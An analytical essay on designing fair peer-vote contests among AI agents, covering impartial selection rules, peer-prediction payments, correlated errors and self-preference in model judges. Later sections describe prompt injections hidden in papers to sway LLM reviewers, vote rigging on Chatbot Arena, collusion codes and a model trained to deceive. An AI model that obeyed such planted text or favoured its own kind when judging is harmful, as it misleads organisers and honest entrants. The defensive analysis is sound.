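The exact version picked about one more of the best proposals than fixed quotas did, and about one fewer than a simple count. The difference was larger when the good proposals happened to bunch together, and the exact version then picked up to five more than fixed quotas did.

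Losing one proposal in thirty seems acceptable in exchange for an impartial rule. However, all the simulated reviewers were honest, so the simulations compare the impartial rule with a simple count that nobody manipulated. They leave out the benefit of preventing manipulation. If agents sabotage one another as much as the designers at Threadless did, that benefit could easily be larger than the loss. The loss grows when there are few prizes. In the example with three groups, fixed quotas miss almost a third of the best entries.

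### PeerNomination and the number of winners

The other solution is to let the number of winners vary. An early rule of this type, Credible Subset, draws the prizes from a pool that contains the genuine winners and any agents that could have won by giving everyone else no points. Those agents would therefore gain nothing by cheating, but this only works if the rule sometimes awards no prizes at all. In our contest, with three prizes and five entries per judge, it would award nothing five times in eight if no agent was close enough to win a prize by cheating.

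PeerNomination, which Mattei and colleagues proposed, is less drastic. Every agent ranks the same number of entries, and every entry has that same number of judges. If a quarter of all entries should win, each judge nominates the top quarter of its list. With nine entries per judge, a quarter is 2.25, so the judge always nominates its top two and has a 25 per cent chance of nominating its third. An entry wins if at least half its judges nominate it.

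The rule is impartial because it considers each entry separately. Marking a rival down may stop the rival from winning a prize, but that doesn't free up a prize for anyone else.

In simulations with 120 agents and between 15 and 35 winners, PeerNomination usually found more of the best entries than Exact Dollar Partition. With nine judges per entry, it came close to an honest count. On average, it selected slightly too many winners, usually by less than one. It still did better when Mattei and colleagues made both rules select the same number. It did worse only when each entry had five judges.

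PeerNomination would fail badly in our contest, where each judge reviews five entries and there are only three prizes. Each judge should nominate the top twentieth of its five entries, which is a quarter of an entry, so it nominates its favourite with a probability of 25 per cent. An entry needs nominations from three of its five judges to win. Even if every agent ranks perfectly, the best entry wins only about 10 per cent of the time, and the organiser awards an average of 0.6 prizes instead of three.

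Mattei and colleagues allow the organiser to raise the nomination quota a little to correct the number of winners. Raising it from 0.25 to about 0.49 would produce three winners on average, but the best entry would still lose more than half the time. It would work much better to have each judge read twenty entries. The best entry would always win, the second-best would win 97 per cent of the time and the third-best 43 per cent. This takes 1,200 readings instead of 300, which would be too many for astronomers but may be acceptable for agents.

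The organiser also has to set the nomination quota before she sees the votes. If she adjusted it afterwards to get exactly three winners, an agent could improve its own chances by marking others down, which would force her to raise the quota.

For the same reason, she can't divide a fixed pot of money among however many winners there are. Each extra winner would shrink the others' share, as in the competitive version of the art experiment, and agents would again have a reason to give rivals low marks. PeerNomination needs a fixed prize per winner and a budget that can grow with the number of winners. It suits a programme that funds about thirty projects better than a contest with three prizes.

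### What an ally in another group can do

These rules stop an agent from helping itself, but its allies can still help it. Suppose our contest uses three groups with one prize each, and agents vote at random for five entries outside their own group. An ordinary entry has a 5 per cent chance of winning. If an agent has one ally in another group who always votes for it, its chance rises to about 9 per cent. The ally gets the same benefit in return, so trading votes still helps both agents.

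Fake accounts also still help. An owner with five spare agents can expect three or four to land outside her main entry's group, where they can vote for it. Her entry then wins about 31 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as with the same accounts and no groups, but still six times as often as an honest entry. Under Dollar Partition, each spare agent's point also raises the quota of her entry's group by a twentieth of a prize.

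Alon and colleagues prove that any impartial rule that also resists pairs of allies is barely better than a lottery. If nobody in our contest votes, at least two of the sixty agents, say Ana and Ben, must have a chance of winning no higher than 3 in 59, or 5.1 per cent. If they then vote for each other, a rule that resists pairs can't improve both their chances, so one of them, say Ana, stays at 5.1 per cent or less. Now suppose Ana withdraws her vote. Her chance stays the same, because under an impartial rule her own vote can't affect it. Ben's vote for her is then the only one in the contest, yet she wins at most 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if the three winners were drawn at random.

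The organiser can do better only if she knows something about who the allies are. According to the paper on Exact Dollar Partition, the rule still resists a conspiracy if all its members are in the same group, because they can't vote for one another or change their group's quota. An organiser who suspects that six accounts share an owner can therefore put all six in one group and assign the rest to groups at random. If she is wrong, the six strangers lose very little, since they can still win and their votes still count in full. So when the funding test described earlier flags a set of accounts, grouping them together is much gentler than deleting their votes or reducing their weight.

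But she should not combine it with fixed quotas, because an owner with twenty accounts would then fill a whole group and be certain to win its prize. Under Dollar Partition, the number of prizes that group won would depend only on the points the other forty agents gave it.

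## Rewarding judges for informative votes

An impartial rule removes an agent's reason to lie but doesn't give it a reason to read the entries it judges. The organiser can provide one by paying for good judgments. The payment should be money or something else that has no effect on the contest. A bonus for the agent's own entry, like the one in the National Science Foundation's trial, would let its votes affect its chances again.

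Rewarding judges for informative votes is difficult because nobody knows for certain which entries are good. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that address this by comparing each judge's report with other judges' reports.

### Why paying for agreement doesn't work

The simplest such rule pays two judges whenever they agree. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two judges who read every entry both approve 40 per cent, both reject 30 per cent and disagree on the other 30 per cent. At a dollar per agreement, they earn an average of 70 cents per entry. If they both approve everything unread, they earn a dollar per entry.

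They may not even need to arrange this in advance. "Approve everything" is an obvious choice for an agent that wants to match a stranger's votes, and the stranger can see that too.

### Scoring the forecast behind a verdict

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser with the first rule that makes honesty a strict equilibrium without anyone checking the answers. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who changes strategy while the others keep theirs does worse.

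Under their rule, published in 2005, a judge still reports only her verdict, but the organiser converts it into a forecast of another judge's verdict. In our example, if one judge approves an entry, the chance that the other does too is 40/55, or 73 per cent. If the first rejects it, the chance that the other approves is 15/45, or 33 per cent. The organiser pays the first judge according to the forecast's accuracy, using a formula whose average payment is highest when the forecast matches the true probabilities.

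One such formula pays a dollar minus the square of the forecast's error. If the forecast is 0.73 and the other judge approves, the error is 0.27 and the payment is 93 cents. If the other judge is honest, a judge who likes an entry expects 80 cents for saying so and 65 cents for lying. A judge who dislikes it expects 78 cents for telling the truth and 62 cents for lying.

If both judges approve everything, they each earn 93 cents, more than the 79 cents that careful judges average. The organiser also has to know in advance how often judges agree. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes how to avoid this by asking the judges themselves or giving each judge several entries.

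### Asking judges to predict one another

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks the judges. Each gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the judges will give each verdict. Her score is

ln(*f*ₖ/*g*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *f*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*f*ⱼ),

where *k* is her own verdict, *f* is the share of judges who gave a verdict, *g* is the geometric mean of all the judges' predictions of that share, and *p* is her own prediction. The first term rewards verdicts that turn out more common than the judges predicted. If 60 per cent approve an entry and the mean prediction was 50 per cent for each verdict, approving earns ln 1.2, or 0.18, and rejecting earns ln 0.8, or −0.22. The second term penalises inaccurate predictions, and the organiser chooses its weight *α*.

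Judges do best by voting honestly because a judge's opinion affects how common she expects that opinion to be. In our example, a judge who likes an entry expects 73 per cent of the others to approve it, but knows that those who dislike it will predict only 33 per cent. She therefore expects the average prediction to be lower than the actual approval rate, which makes "approve" the better answer for her. A judge who dislikes the entry can reason in the same way about rejections.

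The proof assumes that there are many judges, that they start with the same beliefs, and that those with different opinions have different expectations. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and the organiser doesn't need to know anything in advance. Judges earn zero if they all approve and all predicted that everyone would.

However, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, note that the scores always add up to zero when the weight *α* is 1. Even a group of careful judges then averages zero, despite the effort of reading. When *α* is below 1, the careful group's average is positive.

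Five judges per entry are also probably too few, since the number the proof requires depends on beliefs the organiser can't observe. In 2012 Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version that is designed for two possible verdicts and needs only three judges. According to Olckers and Walsh, researchers have since adapted it for entrepreneurs who report on one another.

### Comparing verdicts on different entries

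In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule that rewards two judges when their votes on the same entry match and penalizes them when their votes on different entries match. Judges who approve everything match equally often in both cases, so the reward and the penalty cancel out.

The circular draw described earlier suits this rule. If agent 1 judges entries 2 to 6 and agent 2 judges entries 3 to 7, they share four entries. The organiser pays each agent a dollar for every shared entry on which their verdicts match. She takes back a dollar if agent 1's verdict on entry 2 matches agent 2's verdict on entry 7.

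Two careful judges match on 70 per cent of shared entries. On different entries, their verdicts are independent, so they match 50.5 per cent of the time (0.55 × 0.55 for both approving plus 0.45 × 0.45 for both rejecting). They earn an average of 0.70 − 0.505, or 19.5 cents, per shared entry.

| First judge | Second judge | Match on the same entry | Match on different entries | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
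| Honest | Honest | 70% | 50.5% | 19.5 cents |
| Always approves | Always approves | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always approves | Honest | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | Honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reports the opposite | Reports the opposite | 70% | 50.5% | 19.5 cents |

The rule assumes that the entries look alike before anyone reads them, that judges can't tell which entries they share, and that honest verdicts agree more often than they would by chance. Under these assumptions, two judges get the highest reward when both are honest, though they get the same reward if both report the opposite of what they think.

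With more than two grades, the rule can reward dishonesty. If one judge gives an essay one point out of five, another is likely to give it one or two. Both can then earn more by reporting "one" whenever they think the essay deserves one or two. The original rule assumes that each grade from one judge makes every other grade from a second judge less likely. In 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that this held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none with four or five.

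The Correlated Agreement rule treats two grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance. A one and a two would then match, so judges gain nothing by reporting both as the same grade. No strategy scores higher than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the entries scores zero. The organiser has to know which grades tend to occur together. If there are many entries, she can estimate this from half of them and use the estimate to score judges on the other half.

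*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains the principle behind many such rules. If a judge's reward depends on how much its reports reveal about another judge's reports, it can't increase that reward by distorting its own reports, because distortion never adds information.

### Do people respond to these rules?

Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues point out that participants in one of the successful studies had many possible answers, which made it harder to settle on the same one. Agreeing on an answer would be much easier for judges who can only approve or reject.

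### Peer prediction with language models

Researchers have also used these rules to improve language models' judgments. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), three small models judged whether answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. The rule scores each pair of judges by multiplying the number of joint approvals by the number of joint rejections, then subtracting the product of the two kinds of split (only the first judge approves, or only the second does). With the shares in our example, the score is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0975. Judges who always approve score zero. The software computed this score for two batches of questions, multiplied the results, and shifted each judge towards the verdicts that earned more.

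After ten rounds, the judges' majority vote was right on 87.0 per cent of a set of hard school science questions. An earlier method that rewards agreement between the answering model and a judge reached 77.5 per cent. But the best of the three judges had already scored 82.9 per cent alone, and much of the improvement therefore came from weaker judges catching up. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority scored 22.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing among four options.

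*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores the competing models instead of the judges. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one competitor's answer is before and after reading another competitor's answer. The second competitor earns the natural logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first. If its answer raises the estimate from 20 to 40 per cent, it earns ln 2, or 0.69.

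The expert can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well with an expert about a sixtieth of its size. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using verdicts from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model judge. In other tests, ordinary model judges did worse than chance at spotting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

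A stronger expert can make the scores worse. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, a 7-billion-parameter expert produced a correlation of −0.16, whereas a judge of the same size produced one of 0.24. Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer itself, so it learns little from the competitors. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.66 in science and mathematics and 0.33 elsewhere, but close to zero in the humanities. An organiser would have to test an expert on entries of known quality before trusting it to rank software projects or essays.

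The method also needs the probabilities that the expert assigns to words, which some providers don't reveal. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) describes an alternative that only asks a model whether two responses have the same source.

Mytsyk and colleagues used Prelec's rule to train a small model not to change its answers to match the user's opinion. They sampled 64 responses to each true-or-false question and treated them as 64 judges. When the user stated an opinion, the model changed 23 per cent of its answers before training and 4 per cent afterwards, and its accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Three of the four other models they trained showed little change on the same test, though one of these had rarely changed its answers before training.

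The theory poorly predicted which rules would work. Witkowski and Parkes's version has the stronger guarantee for small groups, but it produced no significant improvement. Rewarding only the predictions worked almost as well as the full rule, although that reward doesn't depend on the answer. With one training run per version and 100 test questions, some of these differences could be due to chance. Training on known correct answers did slightly better than Prelec's rule and used about an eightieth of the computing power.

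### Getting paid for the wrong signal

A more serious problem is that judges can agree on something other than quality. Suppose every agent approves entries whose titles have an even number of letters. Any two agents' votes then always match on the same entry and match half the time on different entries, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they earn 50 cents per entry, while careful judges earn 19.5 cents and have to read the entries.

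Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every rule that relies only on judges' reports and doesn't require the organiser to know in advance how those reports relate. Such a rule can't distinguish opinions about quality from reactions to length, formatting or spelling. If reading takes any effort, there will always be situations in which all the judges do better by relying on these features instead of reading. Agents may not need to coordinate to do this, because copies of the same model may favour long entries without being told to.

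Colluders can use the title rule as a secret code, but a small ring would earn less that way than by judging honestly. Suppose the organiser compares each agent with a randomly chosen judge. A ring member who follows the code earns 50 cents when compared with an ally and nothing when compared with an honest judge. A member who judges honestly earns 19.5 cents when compared with an honest judge and nothing when compared with an ally who follows the code. The code pays better only if allies make up more than 28 per cent of the other judges. In our contest that means at least 17 of the 59, which an owner with enough accounts could reach.

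A ring that wants prizes is harder to deter. In the earlier example with three groups, one ally in another group raised an agent's chance of winning from 5 to about 9 per cent. With $10,000 prizes, that increase is worth about $400, far more than the 19.5 cents paid for an honest verdict. Peer prediction assumes that judges have no interest in the result beyond their payment. An impartial rule nearly ensures this for agents without allies, so a small payment can be enough for them if it covers the cost of reading.

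### Who responds to the payment?

Paying an agent's owner doesn't by itself change the agent's behaviour. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Mytsyk and colleagues, software adjusted the models directly to earn higher scores. A contest organiser can't retrain other people's agents, but she can explain the payment in the instructions and hope that the agents take it into account, or that the owners notice the results and rewrite their own instructions to the agents.

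Payments from a single contest are too noisy to teach owners much. If each comparison is independent and a match pays a dollar, a careful agent that shares five entries with other judges earns 98 cents on average, but about one such agent in six ends up with a negative total. The payments are more likely to influence owners who enter many contests and can see their average.

### Test entries and spot checks

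The organiser can avoid many of these problems if she knows the quality of a few entries. She can pay trusted people to evaluate some entries, or add test entries such as a previous winner and a project that doesn't run. Agents that always approve, report the opposite of what they think or judge by the title would do badly on a well-chosen set. A long, polished but worthless entry would catch agents that judge by length.

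Gao and colleagues compared two ways of combining such checks with payments. In the first, the organiser pays by peer prediction unless she checks the verdict against a trusted evaluation. In the second, she pays a fixed amount unless she checks it. They proved that the first needs at least as many checks as the second under every peer-prediction rule they examined, although they had expected it to need fewer because it uses more information.

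Suppose the organiser pays $5 instead of $1 for each match, reading an entry costs 10 cents, and trusted evaluators agree with careful judges as often as careful judges agree with each other. Before the cost of reading, a careful judge gains 97.5 cents on average from each check, while a judge who follows the title rule gains nothing. If unchecked verdicts earn a fixed amount, reading is worthwhile once the organiser checks just over a tenth of verdicts. If they earn peer-prediction payments, agents that all follow the title rule earn $2.50 per unchecked verdict, so the organiser must check about 65 per cent of verdicts before careful judging pays the group better.

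This comparison assumes the worst case, in which the judges settle on a signal that takes little effort to observe. If they never do, peer prediction needs no checks. But an organiser who can have seven of the sixty entries evaluated should probably use fixed payments with spot checks, which don't depend on what the other agents do. Gao and colleagues mention a peer-grading system of this kind that worked well over three years in a large university class.

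Olckers and Walsh describe a way to test many judges with each trusted evaluation. The organiser has a few entries evaluated and includes one of them in every judge's list, without telling the judges which it is. In our contest, a single evaluated entry could test all sixty agents. However, an owner with several accounts could compare their lists and find the entry that appears in all of them. Rotating among half a dozen evaluated entries would make this harder.

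Planted test entries can't catch favouritism, because a ring member knows which entry belongs to its ally and can judge all the others honestly. To catch it, the organiser has to check real entries after the votes are in. If she checks one verdict in ten, the penalty has to be at least $4,000 to offset the $400 that an ally's vote is worth. But careful judges in our example disagree with the trusted evaluators 30 per cent of the time, so she can't impose that penalty for a single disagreement.

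## Errors and biases that model judges share

Payments and spot checks can get agents to read the entries. But even an agent that reads carefully and votes honestly adds almost nothing to the result if it makes the same mistakes as the agents that have already voted.

### What sixty votes are worth

Suppose *n* agents score an entry and each score contains a random error. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging the scores divides the variance of the error by *n*. If every pair of errors has a correlation *r*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single score. The number of independent agents that would do equally well is therefore

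*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.3, our sixty agents are equivalent to 60/18.7, or about 3.2, independent ones. The first five are equivalent to about 2.3, and adding more agents can never raise this above 1/*r*, or about 3.3.

Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large majority is almost always right, relies on the assumption that *r* is zero. If 61 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. A common way to add correlation is to assume that some entries are easier to judge than others, so the share of voters who get an entry right varies around an average of 60 per cent, following a beta distribution. With *r* = 0.3, the majority of 61 is right only about 64 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a majority of three independent voters (65 per cent).

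The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated and that errors average out to zero. If every agent gives long entries an extra point, the average score for those entries is also a point too high, however many agents vote. An average over pairs can also miss cases where all the agents fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2.3 per cent.

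### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families (developers' lines of related models) whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. A simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors was right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

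People also make the same mistakes as one another, but less often than the models do. Kohli estimates that ten people answering such questions are equivalent to between four and six independent ones. Some of the models' "errors" may be consistent readings of questions on which people disagree. But even on comparisons with fixed right answers, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges. The correlation did less harm there because the majority was right 93 per cent of the time.

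Copies of a single model are worth even fewer independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of copies of one Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. At a correlation of 0.95, sixty copies are worth 1.05 independent votes. Agents in a contest have different instructions and memories, which probably lowers the correlation, but it's hard to say by how much.

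Using better models doesn't stop judges from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But the more accurate two models were, the more alike their mistakes tended to be, even if they came from different companies.

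Models are less likely to make the same mistake when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of models almost never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to a competition mathematics problem, though it did so on 3 per cent of graduate-level science questions. This is compatible with Chen's figure, because 67 models can all fail on a problem and still give different answers. In our contest, misguided votes do little harm if they are spread across fifty weak entries, but a lot if they all go to the same flashy one. When judges vote to approve or reject an entry, all those who are wrong cast the same vote.

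### Judges favour models like themselves

Model judges also give higher marks to competitors whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' exam answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a more capable Llama model's. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. All nine judges favoured models with similar mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

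A judge can overrate a related model without any built-in preference for it, because the two may share errors. If both have learned the same falsehood, the judge will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges also underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they can't give credit for correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. An agent with a much better model than its competitors could therefore lose votes.

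Judges' preference for their own model family also appears when there is no right answer. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared answers to open-ended requests, but never judged their own answers. The study took each family's answers and compared the support they got from different judges. Answers by Yi models, for example, won 49.7 per cent support from the Yi judge and 42.1 per cent from the other judges. Averaged over the four families, a judge from the same family raised support by 6.7 percentage points. The more obvious method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, made the Yi judge look unbiased, because Yi's answers were weak and even the Yi judge didn't rate them highly.

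*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether much newer models favour their own answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight anonymous answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight favoured themselves, by amounts ranging from 0.3 places for a small Qwen model to 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

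When judges favour entries written by their own model, a peer vote gives an advantage to owners who use a popular model. If thirty of our sixty agents run on the same model and the organiser assigns five judges to each entry at random, an entry by one of the thirty gets an average of 2.5 same-model judges, while an entry by the only agent on a rare model gets none. The thirty owners benefit somewhat as a collusion ring would, even though they never agreed to collude.

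### Do models recognise their own text, or is it better?

A model that writes well has good reason to prefer its own text, so researchers test for self-preference by counting how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong or worse than its rival's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that these cases tend to involve hard questions, on which the judge may be guessing. They replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and repeated the comparison. Across 37,448 comparisons, judges voted for the substitute often enough to account for about 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference.

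The remaining tenth was spread unevenly across models. Many smaller models showed no self-preference, but the largest Qwen model in the study voted for its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 54 per cent of the time, 20 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. That figure comes from only 20 problems, though the model showed a similar gap on general-knowledge questions.

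The results for the medical answers look much worse, but they measure something different. A model that believes a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it and then rank highly any answer that recommends it, as a doctor would. Ansari and colleagues haven't yet finished comparing the models' rankings with doctors' rankings, so some of the "biased" judges may have been right and the other seven wrong.

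*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say that it passed if the code was its own as it was if the code came from an unrelated model. Some of that gap may exist because GPT-5's failures are harder to spot. On tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed, GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's. GPT-5 was an extreme case, since the ratio for ten of the twelve judges was between 0.8 and 2.2.

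Pombal and colleagues also asked nine models whether they had written each piece of text. On the coding task, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own work that they recognised and 0.72 for work they didn't. This suggests that recognition matters but doesn't prove it, because a judge may say it wrote a text and prefer that text for the same reason, such as a familiar style. Awuni and colleagues found evidence that familiarity plays a part. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to the judge in an answer from a model in its own family as in one from an unrelated model, and adjusting for predictability cut the family effect by 61 per cent.

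*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the influence of writing style by having models judge story ingredients instead of stories. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients from the same list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections. A simple program correctly identified the model behind half of the selections, compared with a tenth by chance, so the models did have distinctive patterns of choice. Yet the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least four fifths of their ratings.

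The researchers then added labels, some of them false. Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. In ordinary blind judging, style and shared opinions probably matter more than perceived authorship. Models' real names seem to have less effect than the words "your own". When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

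### How recognition defeats a blind vote

A model's owner can deliberately use recognition of its answers to cheat. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified with more than 95 per cent accuracy which model had written an answer. In an offline simulation, about a thousand votes were then enough to change the ranking.

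*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) compares two strategies. The simpler one is to wait for the target model to appear and vote for it. If the site picks two of 190 models at random, the target appears in about 1 per cent of comparisons. The better strategy is to vote in every comparison. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a close rival's defeat can help the target even in comparisons without it. In simulations, a few hundred such votes could improve a model's position.

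Chatbot Arena already blocked automated traffic, limited how fast visitors could vote and looked for malicious users. After working with Huang and colleagues, it began adding logins and another test to tell people from programs. Most of these measures would not help in a contest among agents, where the voters are supposed to be programs. Colluders can also recognize each other's entries more easily there, because they don't need to identify a model's style. Two owners can agree on an unusual phrase to put in their entries, or send each other the text. Hiding names may slightly reduce bias among honest voters, but preventing collusion requires random assignment and ownership checks.

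### Order and length

Model judges can also be swayed by the order in which they read two entries. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, the judges' verdict changed in 55 per cent of comparisons. Random choices would have changed the verdict only half the time, so the judges must often have been choosing based on position. They picked the answer they read first 78 per cent of the time.

Those models date from 2024, and better judges seem less susceptible. Among the eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the more accurate ones tended to have lower rates of reversal (a correlation of −0.96). But an organiser can't assume that every owner will use a good judge.

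Length has a large effect even on current models. In the study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places out of eight, and in simulated consultations with patients, the rise was between 1.7 and 3 places. Longer answers may be more complete, so this isn't necessarily a bias. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paired long answers with unrelated questions, and some judges still gave the answers high scores.

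### Instructions hidden in entries

In June 2025, people noticed prompt injections in several research papers posted online. The authors had hidden text, typically in white type, addressed to any language model that might review the paper.

It is unclear how well the original attempts worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which GPT-4o reviewed two papers with such text added. It gave them average ratings of 8.7 and 8, but it had already rated them very highly without the text. It also still listed weaknesses, which the hidden text was meant to prevent.

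More careful attacks do work. *ChatGPT* (2025) summarises an experiment with 26 papers rejected by the ICLR conference, in which well-crafted hidden text reliably changed the tone of reviews by four commercial models or disrupted the reviews entirely. The scores of rejected papers also have more room to rise than those of papers that already score 8. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), which used real review data, concludes that even simple attacks pose a high risk.

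In July 2025 the organisers of ICML, another machine-learning conference, declared it scientific misconduct to hide text to obtain a favourable review from a language model. Such a rule may deter researchers, who have reputations to protect, but the owner of an anonymous agent has much less to lose.

Shared weaknesses make these attacks more dangerous in a peer vote, because text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many other copies. An attacker who finds text that works on the model behind half of our agents can expect to influence two or three of the five judges assigned to her entry.

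The organiser can look for hidden text by comparing what a person sees on the page with what software extracts from the file. *ChatGPT* mentions a detector that treats any mismatch as a sign of hidden text, then checks that text for instructions. A simpler method is to convert every entry to plain text and show everyone exactly that text. Neither method stops an attacker from writing instructions in visible text.

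The organiser can also separate instructions from the material to be judged, by sending each entry in a clearly marked field and telling agents to treat everything inside it as evidence, never as a request. This helps only if the model follows this instruction. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) notes that most defences target web pages and other outside material, and that hardly anyone had tested them systematically on submitted documents.

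In a contest, each owner also decides what else goes into the agent's prompt. The organiser could therefore test the agents themselves by adding a harmless instruction to one of her test entries, such as to include a certain word in the written reasons. She could then discount the votes of agents that obeyed. An owner can limit the damage from harmful instructions by having the agent read entries in a session that can only return scores, with no access to its wallet or password.

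### Does it help to mix model families?

Mixing families makes a vote fairer, but it adds less information than one might expect. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel gave as much information as 1.9 independent votes, slightly less than all nine judges gave. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different developers.

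Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two judges each approve a bad entry with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation *r*, they both approve it with probability

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If two judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time (*p*) and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 (*r*), both are wrong in 8.8 per cent of cases. Using less similar judges, with *r* at 0.2, lowers this to 7.2 per cent. Keeping *r* at 0.3 but using judges that are wrong only 15 per cent of the time lowers it to 6.1 per cent.

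Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models by reading their verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activity, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

The case for mixing model families is stronger for favouritism. In Pombal and colleagues' coding test, GPT-5 judging alone was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced that to 4 times. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's mix of families from equal weights altered 18.5 per cent of its decisions.

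An organiser who can't choose which models enter a peer vote can still give each model family equal weight in the count. Suppose forty of our agents run on one model and two other models have ten agents each. If errors have a correlation of 0.95 within a model and 0.3 between models, a simple count is equivalent to 1.6 independent votes, and a count that weights the three families equally is equivalent to 1.9. More complex weights are unlikely to add much. The most reliable methods Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

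Giving each model family equal weight also creates a new way to cheat. Each of the ten agents on a less common model has four times the influence of one of the forty, and the only agent on a rare model would have as much influence as all forty together. An owner could register an agent on a rare model, or falsely claim to have done so, since the organiser usually can't check which model an agent runs on. It would be safer to count most votes equally and cap any one family's share at, say, half.

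Alternatively, the organiser could assign judges so that no agent judges an entry from its own model family. This removes direct family preference without changing anyone's weight, but it can divide the work very unevenly. If forty agents used one model, the other twenty would have to make all 200 judgments of those agents' entries, or ten each, while the forty would judge an average of only two and a half entries each. The organiser would also have to rely on owners to say which models their agents use.

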